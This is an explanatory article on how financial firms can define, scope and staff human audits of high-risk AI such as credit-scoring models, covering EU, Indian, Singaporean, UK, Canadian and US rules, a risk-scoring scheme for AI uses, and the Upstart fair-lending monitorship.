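# Human audits of high-risk AI in financial firms: who audits, what is checked, what is recorded and when a system is suspended

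## What a human audit of an AI system is, and which rules call for one

A human audit of an AI system is a planned examination of the system and the controls around it, carried out by people who did not build it and do not run it, that ends in written findings. Financial firms use these systems to help decide who gets a loan, what insurance costs or what advice a client receives, and a faulty one can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Regulators in several countries now expect people to check these systems, but few of the rules specify who should check them or how.

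A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month, 7,000 from people in group A and 3,000 from people in group B. The groups could be men and women, or any other division that matters under discrimination law. The lender's AI decides 8,000 applications alone and refers the other 2,000 to 20 loan officers, who see its recommendation before they decide. Each officer handles about 100 referred cases a month, or roughly five per working day. Over a year, the AI decides 96,000 applications that no employee looks at.

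The lender's board wants a written audit requirement, which has to answer five questions:

- Who audits?
- When?
- What do they check?
- What do they record?
- What result takes the system out of use?

A sentence such as "staff will regularly review the AI's decisions" does not specify who audits the system, what they check, what they record or when the system is suspended. An officer who clicks "agree" a hundred times a month without examining the decisions would satisfy it.

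### Audit, validation, monitoring and case review

Part of the trouble is that people in the industry use "review" for at least four different activities. One example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a self-employed electrician applies to the lender for a loan, the AI recommends refusal, and the case is among the 2,000 that go to an officer.

**Validation** is expert testing of whether a model works as intended and where it fails. Months before the electrician applied, specialists ran the lender's model on old loans and compared its predictions with what borrowers had repaid. Suppose they found that the model ranked salaried applicants well but self-employed ones rather badly, because self-employed income varies, and recorded this as a limitation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American banking agencies, places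 validation before a model's first use in normal cases. If an urgent business need requires earlier use, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. Validators also test the model again later, for instance after a change to it.

**Case review** is a person's check of one AI recommendation or action, before or after it takes effect. The loan officer opens the electrician's file, sees that the AI recommends refusal, reads the accounts, and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it (decides against it). Of the four activities, only case review is likely to help this electrician in time.

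An officer can't see a pattern in the AI's recommendations from their own cases alone. Suppose the AI recommends approval for 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and an officer's 100 cases have the same mix of groups as the whole. The officer would see about 42 favourable recommendations out of 70 in group A and 15 out of 30 in group B. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of a random fluctuation) is about 11 percentage points in a sample that small, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Across all 10,000 applications, the standard error falls to about one point, and the same gap is too large to put down to chance.

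That second calculation is part of **monitoring**, the routine, mostly automatic measurement of a system in use between audits. At the end of the month, the electrician's application is one row in a table. Software counts the approvals in each group and the applications with missing data, and calculates the share of recommendations that officers overrode. It later adds the loans that went unpaid. Monitoring would show the ten-point gap quickly, but it would not establish whether the gap has a lawful explanation or whether anybody read the report.

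An **audit** examines what was left unresolved. Some months later, an auditor draws the electrician's file as part of a sample. The auditor checks whether the refusal was a sound credit decision, whether the version of the model that scored the application matched the one the validators tested, and whether the validators' warning about self-employed applicants reached the loan officers. The auditor also checks how long the officer spent on the file and, if the monitoring software raised an alert that month, who received it and what that person did. The auditor writes up the answers, and somebody at the lender has to respond to them.

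So an audit covers the other three activities as well as the model, which is mainly what separates it from validation. A validator may be just as independent of the developers as an auditor, but tests only the model, while the auditor also tests the people and procedures that are supposed to control it. A firm can therefore do validation well and still fail an audit. In the electrician's case, the validators did their job properly, but the firm may not have acted on their warning.

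If the AI had refused the electrician's application on its own, as it does with many of the other 8,000 applications each month, there would have been no case review. An auditor checking a sample of decisions might then have been the first person to open the file.

The published rules do not keep to these four meanings. The American guidance includes ongoing monitoring as a component of validation. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) lists, among its measures for human oversight, a periodic human review of model outputs and model-driven decisions to find anomalies. An audit would meet that description, and so, arguably, would a team leader's quarterly look at a few of the officers' files. A firm's policy that copies such a phrase will be just as ambiguous unless it defines the words first.

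### The three lines

Financial firms usually divide the control of risk among three groups of staff, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the department responsible for the risk. At the example lender, this is the lending department, including the manager responsible for the model and the 20 officers who work with it. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, usually including validators, who challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two. In most firms it reports to the board or a board committee, so that the managers whose work it examines cannot suppress its findings.

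The Indian draft applies this scheme to models almost word for word. Model owners are the first line, an independent function for model risk management and validation is the second, and internal audit is the third. The draft's definition of a validator requires independence from the model's development, ownership and use.

The American agencies are less strict about structure. They want the experts who challenge a model to be independent enough to stay objective and to have enough standing in the bank to get changes made, but they hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank is organised. They are clearer about internal audit's role. If a bank involves internal audit in model risk, the auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, and they don't repeat the validators' work.

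In the electrician's case, the first line failed if the officer never saw the warning about self-employed applicants, and the second line failed if nobody there followed up on its own finding. Internal audit should discover both failures. But it works to a plan, and if the plan leaves out the scoring model, the lender can have all three lines and still have no audit of its AI.

### Provider and deployer

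The three lines describe duties inside one firm. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common AI rules across the Union, also distinguishes between firms that provide AI systems and firms that use them. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A **deployer** uses the system. If the example lender buys its scoring software from a vendor and runs it as delivered, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender built the software itself, the lender is both.

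The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes providers as developers and deployers as users. This is a workable shorthand, but it misleads in the fairly common case where a bank pays a contractor to write a model and then puts it into service under the bank's own name. The bank is a provider even though it developed nothing. Under the Act, a deployer can also become a provider later, for example by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A lender that buys a scoring model and then reworks it heavily may therefore take on the vendor's duties without having planned to.

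How much an auditor can demand to see depends on whether the firm is the system's provider or its deployer. The provider is responsible for design, testing and technical documentation. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its performance. If a lender is only a deployer, its auditor may need a contract clause to get access to the training data.

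Bank supervisors elsewhere expect more of firms that use a vendor's model. The Indian draft makes the regulated firm responsible for the outcomes of every model it uses, and requires it to arrange its own independent validation even if the vendor supplies a certificate. The American agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code or data as proprietary, but they apply the same principles to vendor models as to models built in-house.

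### Law, supervisory expectations and advice

Six official documents matter most here, and some are much more binding than others. A law binds the firm, and an authority can punish a breach. A supervisory expectation is a standard a supervisor uses to judge a firm. Falling short of it is not in itself an offence, but the supervisor can press for changes and take a less favourable view of the firm as a whole. Ignoring advice has no consequences in itself.

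| Document | Force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Law | Reported to apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectation | Issued; reported to apply in phases from October 2027 and October 2028 |
| India: Reserve Bank guidance on model risk | Supervisory expectation | Reported final on 3 December 2026 |
| UK: PRA statement SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | In effect since May 2024 |
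| Canada: OSFI Guideline E-23 | Supervisory expectation | Takes effect in May 2027 |
| US: guidance SR 26-2 | Advice | In effect since April 2026 |

The only law in the table, then, does not yet bind the example lender.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used to judge individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Firms that breach the duties for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

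These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards were late and member states were late in setting up the bodies that govern and assess compliance. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began until someone changes their design significantly, which matters to a lender whose model is already running.

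Even once the duties apply, they will not require an audit in the sense used here. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own conformity with the Act and needs no outside examiner. The lender must oversee and monitor the system, but is largely free to decide whether independent people check how well it does so.

**India.** The Reserve Bank's guidance comes nearer to calling for an audit, since the draft makes internal audit the third line for every model. It took comments on the draft until 24 July 2026. Two press reports, EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) and a Telugu-language item from Suryaa News (2026), date the final version to 3 December, but neither gives a starting date. The final version follows the draft on the points EconoTimes covers in detail: independent validation, board-level approval of high-risk models and people's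 power to suspend a system. The internal audit provisions probably survived too, though this is an inference.

The draft guidance covers all banks, including rural co-operatives, as well as non-bank lenders and credit information companies, but not insurers. It sets out supervisory expectations and uses "should" almost throughout. Where it conflicts with one of the Reserve Bank's binding Directions, the Direction takes precedence. The Reserve Bank may add further requirements specific to AI but has given no timetable.

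**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026. They have the widest reach of the six documents because they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026). Firms may phase them in, and should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, describes the first phase as oversight and risk management systems and the second as life-cycle controls and capability. Life-cycle controls would normally include testing and monitoring a model, so a Singaporean lender may need its committees and policies in place a year before the checks those committees will supervise.

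Under MAS's general position, a firm that ignores a guideline commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but its record of following MAS's guidelines can affect how MAS rates its risk. In March 2026, MAS published a separate handbook that a consortium of 24 financial firms helped to write. The handbook is only advice.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate regulatory capital with their own models. In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated institutions, including insurers, and explicitly covers AI models.

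**United States.** The Federal Reserve issued its guidance on 17 April 2026 as letter SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the agencies' main text on model risk since 2011, so a policy that still cites SR 11-7 cites a withdrawn document. The new guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An American lender that never audits its model therefore breaks no rule in SR 26-2, but a footnote says the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

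The guidance covers conventional statistical models and most AI of the kind used for credit scoring. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. Under the Indian draft, however, even a spreadsheet counts as a model if the lender uses it to set interest rates.

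The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The example lender is almost certainly smaller. Even if it approved all 120,000 applications it receives each year, at a generous $20,000 each, and nobody repaid anything for five years, it would have $12 billion of personal loans on its books. It is therefore outside the guidance's main audience unless it has other large businesses or belongs to a much bigger bank. The agencies add that the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually many or unusually complex models.

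Such a lender's board can still adopt the document's parts on validation, monitoring and internal audit as the lender's own policy. Staff then have to follow them, and auditors can test the lending department against a definite text.

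## Deciding which uses of AI need an audit

An audit requirement should apply to each use of a model rather than to the model itself. Suppose the example lender licenses a general-purpose language model, and for six months its staff use it to draft internal memos. Then a team leader in the lending department starts pasting applicants' bank statements into it and asking whether the applicants can afford the loan. The model is the same as before, but its mistakes can now lead to someone being refused a loan, and earlier tests of its memos would not show how well it judges affordability. A lender that classifies uses would have a new use to rate, whereas one that classifies models would have rated this one as harmless at the start and had no reason to review it.

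The American agencies take a similar view in SR 26-2, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and a bank that extends a model to a new purpose should reassess the model's limitations and the existing controls. Under the EU's AI Act, too, a system's class depends on its intended purpose. A lender can also become the provider of a general-purpose system by putting it to one of the Act's listed uses.

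A legislature or regulator can publish a list of high-risk uses to audit, or the firm can score the risk of each of its own uses and audit those above a threshold.

### Lists of high-risk uses

The EU lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III of the AI Act, and two entries directly concern financial firms. Point 5(b) covers the creditworthiness and credit scores of people rather than companies, and point 5(c) covers life and health insurance.

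Both entries are short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft for consultation in May and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*).

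| Use of AI | Class under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for consumer loans or mortgages | High-risk |
| Setting interest rates, in a system separate from the credit assessment | Not high-risk |
| Scoring people only for travel or leisure loans, or only for margin lending | Not high-risk |
| Watching for signs of default after the loan is granted, for internal purposes only | Not high-risk |
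| Assessing risk or setting premiums for life and health insurance | High-risk |
| Assessing risk or setting premiums for car and home insurance | Not high-risk |
| Handling health insurance claims | Not high-risk |

The example lender's scoring model is high-risk. A provider can avoid this classification only by showing that its system is intended solely for non-essential services, and although some of this lender's customers borrow for a holiday, others borrow to replace a broken boiler. The self-employed electrician also counts as a natural person. The Commission would exclude a system that scored the electrician's business using only business data, but this is a personal loan and the model uses data on personal finances. If the lender also sold insurance that repays a loan when the borrower dies, an AI that assessed applicants for that cover would fall under point 5(c).

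**Fraud detection.** Point 5(b) exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. The Commission interprets this as covering only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. A tool that spots forged payslips is therefore not high-risk, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. Point 5(c) has no such exemption, so an insurer's pricing system is still high-risk if the insurer adds a fraud feature to it, although a genuinely separate fraud tool is not.

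**The Article 6(3) exemption.** A provider can also argue that its system, although on the list, does too little to matter. Article 6(3) allows this if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into structured data
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
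- performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before somebody assesses them.

The provider judges whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but the Commission wants it to interpret the conditions narrowly. A tool that ranks or scores the material in a file does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work.

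A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Scoring an individual's credit almost by definition evaluates that person's economic situation, so a lender is very unlikely to be able to exempt its scoring model this way. The exemption is more useful for a tool that converts payslips into text.

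A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. The EU's amending law of July 2026 simplified the registration form but kept both duties.

In a November 2024 circular, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) classes the use of generative AI language models to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and sets extra controls for high-risk uses. The EU's list of high-risk uses has two financial entries, and neither covers investment advice.

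A firm can't easily argue its way out of a list of high-risk uses. Two lenders with the same kind of scoring model get the same classification, and a vendor knows it before selling the software. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), providers that market general-purpose AI for a wide range of tasks might not avoid the high-risk class simply by excluding those tasks in their terms of service.

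A list can miss harms its drafters didn't have in mind. The Commission's draft, for example, leaves out claims handling, even though an AI that wrongly rejects a health insurance claim can do more damage than one that sets the premium slightly too high.

### Scores for the firm's own uses

MAS proposed three criteria in the consultation before its guidelines. The legal guide Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes them as impact (what could follow if the AI fails or someone misuses it), complexity (from the technology, its novelty or the data) and reliance (how far people take part in or oversee the process the AI supports). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) confirms that firms should apply the final guidelines in proportion to risk. MAS very likely kept the three criteria.

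Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model does and how important that is, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. The agencies treat complexity separately, as part of what they call inherent risk. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it can limit its work to identifying the model, monitoring it and watching for conditions that would make it material.

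SR 26-2 and MAS's proposal differ most in whose losses they count. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and measures exposure by a model's importance to the bank. Under this approach, a small loan product that unfairly refuses 500 people a year might count as very little risk. MAS's proposal, as the compliance consultancy Waystone summarises it in *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), counts impact on customers as well as on operations and compliance. MAS's criteria are the better starting point for deciding which uses need a human audit, because the people an audit protects are often customers whose individual losses are too small to matter to the bank.

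Scoring can pick up uses that no legislator thought of, and it lets a small firm concentrate on the few that could do real harm. But the department that would be audited often supplies the scores, and it has an interest in keeping them low.

The example lender's board should therefore use both methods. It should require an audit of every use on a legal list that applies to the lender, whatever its score, and of any other use with a high score.

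### The inventory

A firm can only classify the uses of AI it knows about, so MAS's proposal asks firms to set criteria and a process for identifying where they use AI, and to keep a complete and current inventory that includes third-party AI. The law firm Rajah & Tann notes in *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* that MAS's handbook also covers this work.

According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, an entry should include the system's purpose, scope, model type, data, dependencies, life-cycle stage and risk rating, whether anyone has validated it, and who is responsible for it. The most important choice for the example lender is to give each *use* its own entry, so the language model from the start of this section would have one entry for memos and another for affordability checks.

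Many banks already keep an inventory of models, which SR 26-2, the American guidance, describes as common industry practice. This is a useful but incomplete base, because an inventory that copies the guidance's scope would omit language models.

The lender can search for missing uses in two ways. It can start with the software, checking purchase records, licence lists, and the release notes in which vendors announce new AI features in existing products. It can also start with decisions about customers, such as refusing a loan or referring a missed payment to debt collectors, and ask the staff involved which tools they used. The second search is slower, but it is the one likely to find the team leader with the bank statements.

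An auditor can test the inventory the same way. Suppose staff use an unlisted tool in 10% of loan decisions. If the auditor picks 30 decisions at random and traces every tool that contributed to them, the chance of missing the unlisted tool is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This assumes the tool leaves a trace or staff answer honestly, so the auditor should ask without suggesting that staff will be disciplined for their answers.

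### Scoring three uses at the example lender

The following scale is purely illustrative. It borrows MAS's three criteria and gives each a score from 1 to 3.

- **Impact:** 1 if customers would not notice an error, 2 if an error causes a delay or a small loss that the lender can put right, 3 if it can cost someone a loan or a lot of money.
- **Complexity:** 1 if staff can work out each result by hand, 2 if specialists can explain the main reasons for it, 3 if nobody can explain it reliably.
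- **Reliance:** 1 if the output is a minor aid to work that people do anyway, 2 if people act on it after checking it, 3 if it takes effect without a check.

A use that scores 7 or more in total falls in the top class and needs an audit. Uses with lower totals stay in the inventory, and the lender monitors them.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
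| Fraud alerts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Internal summaries | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | No |

Loan decisions get the maximum score for reliance because the AI makes most of them alone. The summaries cover policy documents and meetings, and staff can open the originals.

The fraud-detection system's audit score depends on what the lender does after an alert. Suppose the system flags 300 applications a month, of which 30 turn out to be fraudulent. An analyst currently investigates each alert, so the 270 honest applicants wait a few days longer for their money. If the lender saves on analysts by letting the system reject flagged applications automatically, reliance rises from 2 to 3, the total reaches 7, and the use needs an audit. Impact arguably rises too, because the lender would turn away 3,240 honest applicants a year. The system's classification under the EU's list would stay the same, because its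 main purpose would still be to detect fraud.

The score for internal summaries can change just as easily. If loan officers start reading an AI summary of an applicant's file instead of the file itself, an error can lead them to deny the loan. The impact score then rises from 1 to 3, which alone brings the total to 7.

This sensitivity is common on the scale. Of the 27 possible combinations of scores, seven total 6 and six total 7, and in those 13 a one-point change in one score can move the use into or out of the top class. The lender should write down the assumption behind each score, such as "an analyst investigates every alert before the applicant hears anything", and rescore the use when the assumption stops being true.

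Adding up the scores also lets a low score offset a high one. For example, a simple mortgage scorecard may be easy for staff to check by hand, and an officer may confirm its result before each refusal. It gets 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 2 for reliance. The total of 6 exempts it from the audit, even though it is used to decide who can buy a home. Putting every use with an impact score of 3 in the top class would be a simpler fix than a more complex formula.

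### How classification fails

The most basic failure is leaving a use of AI out of the inventory, because then nobody scores it. Two other failures are harder to spot because their paperwork looks complete.

**Splitting a decision.** Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a chain of smaller tools that together refuse the electrician. One extracts income from bank statements, another labels the income "stable" or "variable", and a fixed rule then refuses anyone with variable income who asks for more than a certain amount. The lending department leaves the chain out of the inventory because the extraction tool looks procedural, the labelling tool doesn't refuse anyone itself, and the rule isn't AI.

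Under the Commission's draft, if several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the provider must classify them as one system, and an exemption for one part doesn't exempt the combination. The same applies to AI agents that act in sequence. A procedural function can keep its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. SR 26-2 is less specific but recommends assessing risk in aggregate, including how models interact and depend on each other. The lender can avoid assessing the parts separately by organizing its inventory by decision and listing under each one every tool and rule that contributes, whether or not it counts as AI.

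**Adding a nominal sign-off.** The lending department could also appoint a supervisor to approve the 8,000 automatic decisions each month. It might then argue that the AI only informs a human decision, which would lower the reliance score from 3 to 1 and the total from 8 to 6. Over 21 working days, the supervisor would have to approve about 381 decisions a day, or about one every 75 seconds for eight hours without a break.

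In the EU, requiring a supervisor's approval would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's position is that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. Under MAS's idea of reliance, the approval could lower a system's assessed risk, at least as Chambers describes it, because more human involvement means less reliance. Waystone's summary ties reliance to mission-critical decisions and customer outcomes, and on that reading the approval would make little difference.

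Mondaq distinguishes between inherent materiality, which is the risk before controls, and residual materiality, which is the risk that remains after them. The lender should use the inherent score to decide whether to audit, without counting the supervisor's sign-off as a control. The audit is partly meant to test whether that sign-off has any effect, so the lender can't avoid the audit by assuming that it does.

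### What happened when employers classified themselves

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether their automated hiring and promotion tools need an audit. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses a covered tool to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer that regards the output as one factor among many can conclude that it needs no audit.

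In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have used one but decided that it fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases from disobedience, a problem the researchers named "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply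 to it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the law was enforced. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right department.

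Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city, and the auditors identified "potential" violations without ruling on them. But both reviews covered the same companies, so the difference between one and 17 probably has more to do with how hard each reviewer looked than with the employers.

The incentive is much the same in lending as in hiring, although the two businesses differ and bank supervisors can demand documents that a student investigator can't. The AI Act only partly removes this incentive. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must register its system, so an authority can find it. A provider that decides its system isn't on the list at all, for instance because its main purpose is fraud detection, doesn't have to register it, so there may be no public record of the system.

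The example lender can close this gap internally by listing uses that need no audit in the same inventory as those that do. Each entry for a use that needs no audit should include the reason for the decision, the assumption that would reverse it if proved false, and the name of someone outside the department concerned who agreed.

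## Who carries out the audit and who answers for it

The example lender's board has to choose an auditor for its loan-decision system. The lender already employs three candidates: the business owner (the lending manager responsible for the model), the validation team and internal audit. It could also hire an outside auditor. The fifth candidate is a monitor, an outside examiner whom the lender appoints by agreement with its critics or because a court or regulator orders it to.

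| Candidate | What it can see | What it knows best | Who pays it | What it cannot credibly judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Every file and complaint in the lending department | How officers really use the AI | The lender, often with a bonus tied to lending | Its own department |
| Validation team | The model, its data and test results | Statistics and modelling | The lender, through the risk department | Its own tests |
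| Internal audit | Almost anything inside the lender | Controls and evidence | The lender, on a budget the board approves | Systems it helped to design, and the board it reports to |
| Outside auditor | Whatever its contract opens to it | Testing methods, and how other lenders compare | The lender, which can replace it | Systems it advised on, and what happens after it leaves |
| Monitor | Whatever the agreement or order opens to it | The complaint that led to its appointment | Usually the lender, on terms it cannot change alone | Anything outside its mandate |

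The business owner is the easiest candidate to rule out as auditor. A lending manager, for example, sets the targets that keep the officers busy, and so would be auditing the effects of their own decisions. The auditor should still interview the manager, who may know better than anyone that officers skim the accounts on busy Fridays.

### Effective challenge

The American guidance, SR 26-2, contains a standard that helps in comparing the other four. The Federal Reserve and other agencies call it **effective challenge**, which means critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get the model changed where necessary. They need enough knowledge to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to make somebody act on it.

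An auditor who lacks any one of expertise, authority or independence can be ineffective. A recent graduate on the validation team might prove that the model ranks self-employed applicants badly, but the head of lending could ignore the memo. The head of lending could order a change but may have a bonus that depends on the number of loans. A retired judge on the board would have independence and authority but probably couldn't follow the validation report.

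An auditor can assess the validators' expertise by asking what faults they have found that the developers had missed, and their independence by asking who decides their pay and promotion. To assess their standing, the auditor can check what happened to their requests. If the validators asked for 12 changes over two years and the lending department made two of them, without good reasons for refusing the rest, the validators lack standing whatever their job titles.

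Internal audit is responsible for checks like these under SR 26-2. In the electrician's case, the auditors would trace what happened to the validators' warning about self-employed applicants rather than build a new test of the model.

This division of labour saves money and keeps the auditors independent of the validation work they judge. But auditors who know little about modelling may check only that a validation report exists and has the right signatures. The lender can reduce this risk by having internal audit reproduce one or two important results from each validation report, using the original data. The guidance does not rule this out, since it says only that auditors would "generally" not duplicate validation.

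### Inside or outside auditors

India and the EU differ on whether a high-risk system needs an examiner from outside the firm. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India published the report of its committee on responsible AI in finance, known as the FREE-AI committee. The committee recommended that firms conduct internal audits in proportion to risk, commission independent third-party audits of high-risk or complex uses, and review the whole audit framework at least every two years (Lexplosion Solutions, *RBI's Move Toward Ethical And Responsible AI In Financial Sector*, 2025).

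The committee's recommendations are not binding. The Reserve Bank referred to the report in its December 2026 guidance, but EconoTimes describes that guidance as requiring independent validation. Under the earlier draft, a firm's own second line could do this. An Indian lender should therefore treat outside audits as something the Reserve Bank may ask for later.

In the EU, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses itself under the internal control procedure in Article 43 of the AI Act. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the system's design and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems need an outside examiner, called a notified body.

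According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, partly because professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety. The Commission can extend it to credit scoring later. For now, a European lender can build, assess and use its own model, although the authorities can still investigate it.

The best argument for outside auditors is that everyone inside the lender depends on it for a living. The head of internal audit may report to a board committee, but a finding that the model wrongly refuses people in group B could embarrass the same directors who approved the model. Staff who have seen only one model also can't tell whether a ten-point gap between groups is unusual, but outsiders who have worked for ten lenders can.

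Defenders of internal audit reply that an outside auditor also depends on the lender, which pays the auditor and can choose another next time. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that this matters. Factories there used to choose and pay their outside auditors, who systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

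Auditors of banks have the same incentive to please the client as auditors of factories, and it may be more dangerous in lending. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model is fair, so an auditor has more room to favour the client. This may be another reason why nearly all the bias audits published under New York's hiring law were favourable.

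The best argument for internal auditors is their access to the lender. They work there all year, whereas an outside team might spend six weeks there. They can open a file without negotiating a contract, hear about problems from staff, and return after three months to check whether anyone fixed a fault. But a team that examines the same system every year can get used to its defects, and the lender can keep an embarrassing internal report confidential.

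The example lender should probably use both internal and outside auditors. Internal audit can do the regular work, because most of the failures in the electrician's case lie in procedures it can follow across departments. An outside auditor should examine the loan-decision system less often and check a sample of internal audit's work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the terms of an auditor's appointment matter at least as much as whether the auditor is an outsider. The board's audit committee should therefore choose the outside auditor and control the fee, and the lending department should have no say in either.

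### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented case of outsiders examining a lending model involves Upstart, an American company whose AI assesses personal loan applicants for banks and other lenders. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, published a report on Upstart's use of applicants' education data. The report concluded that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. Several senators also wrote to the company, which later agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let a monitor test its model.

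**Appointment.** The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out how Upstart's monitor was appointed and paid. All the parties agreed on the law firm Relman Colfax, which brought in the firms Sentrana and BLDS for the technical work. Upstart paid the fee, which was capped at $1.75 million and could not depend on the findings. Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause, explained in writing to the other parties. The example lender receives 360,000 applications in three years, so a $1.75 million fee would cost it about $4.86 per application.

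After consulting the parties, the monitor chose the tests, and Upstart had to supply the data for them. Upstart could withhold sensitive technical information, such as source code, unless the monitor considered it reasonably necessary.

The parties had two weeks to comment on each draft report and another 30 days to resolve their differences with the monitor, who had the final say. But the monitor could not publish Upstart's specific results on any test, so the public learned that there was a gap in approvals but not how large it was.

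In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, the monitor Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that individual variables in the model acted as close substitutes for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method could not rule out combinations of variables that did. It also found that the model approved Black applicants less often, by a margin large enough to matter in practice. Relman Colfax drew no conclusion about whether Upstart had broken the law. Upstart called such approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

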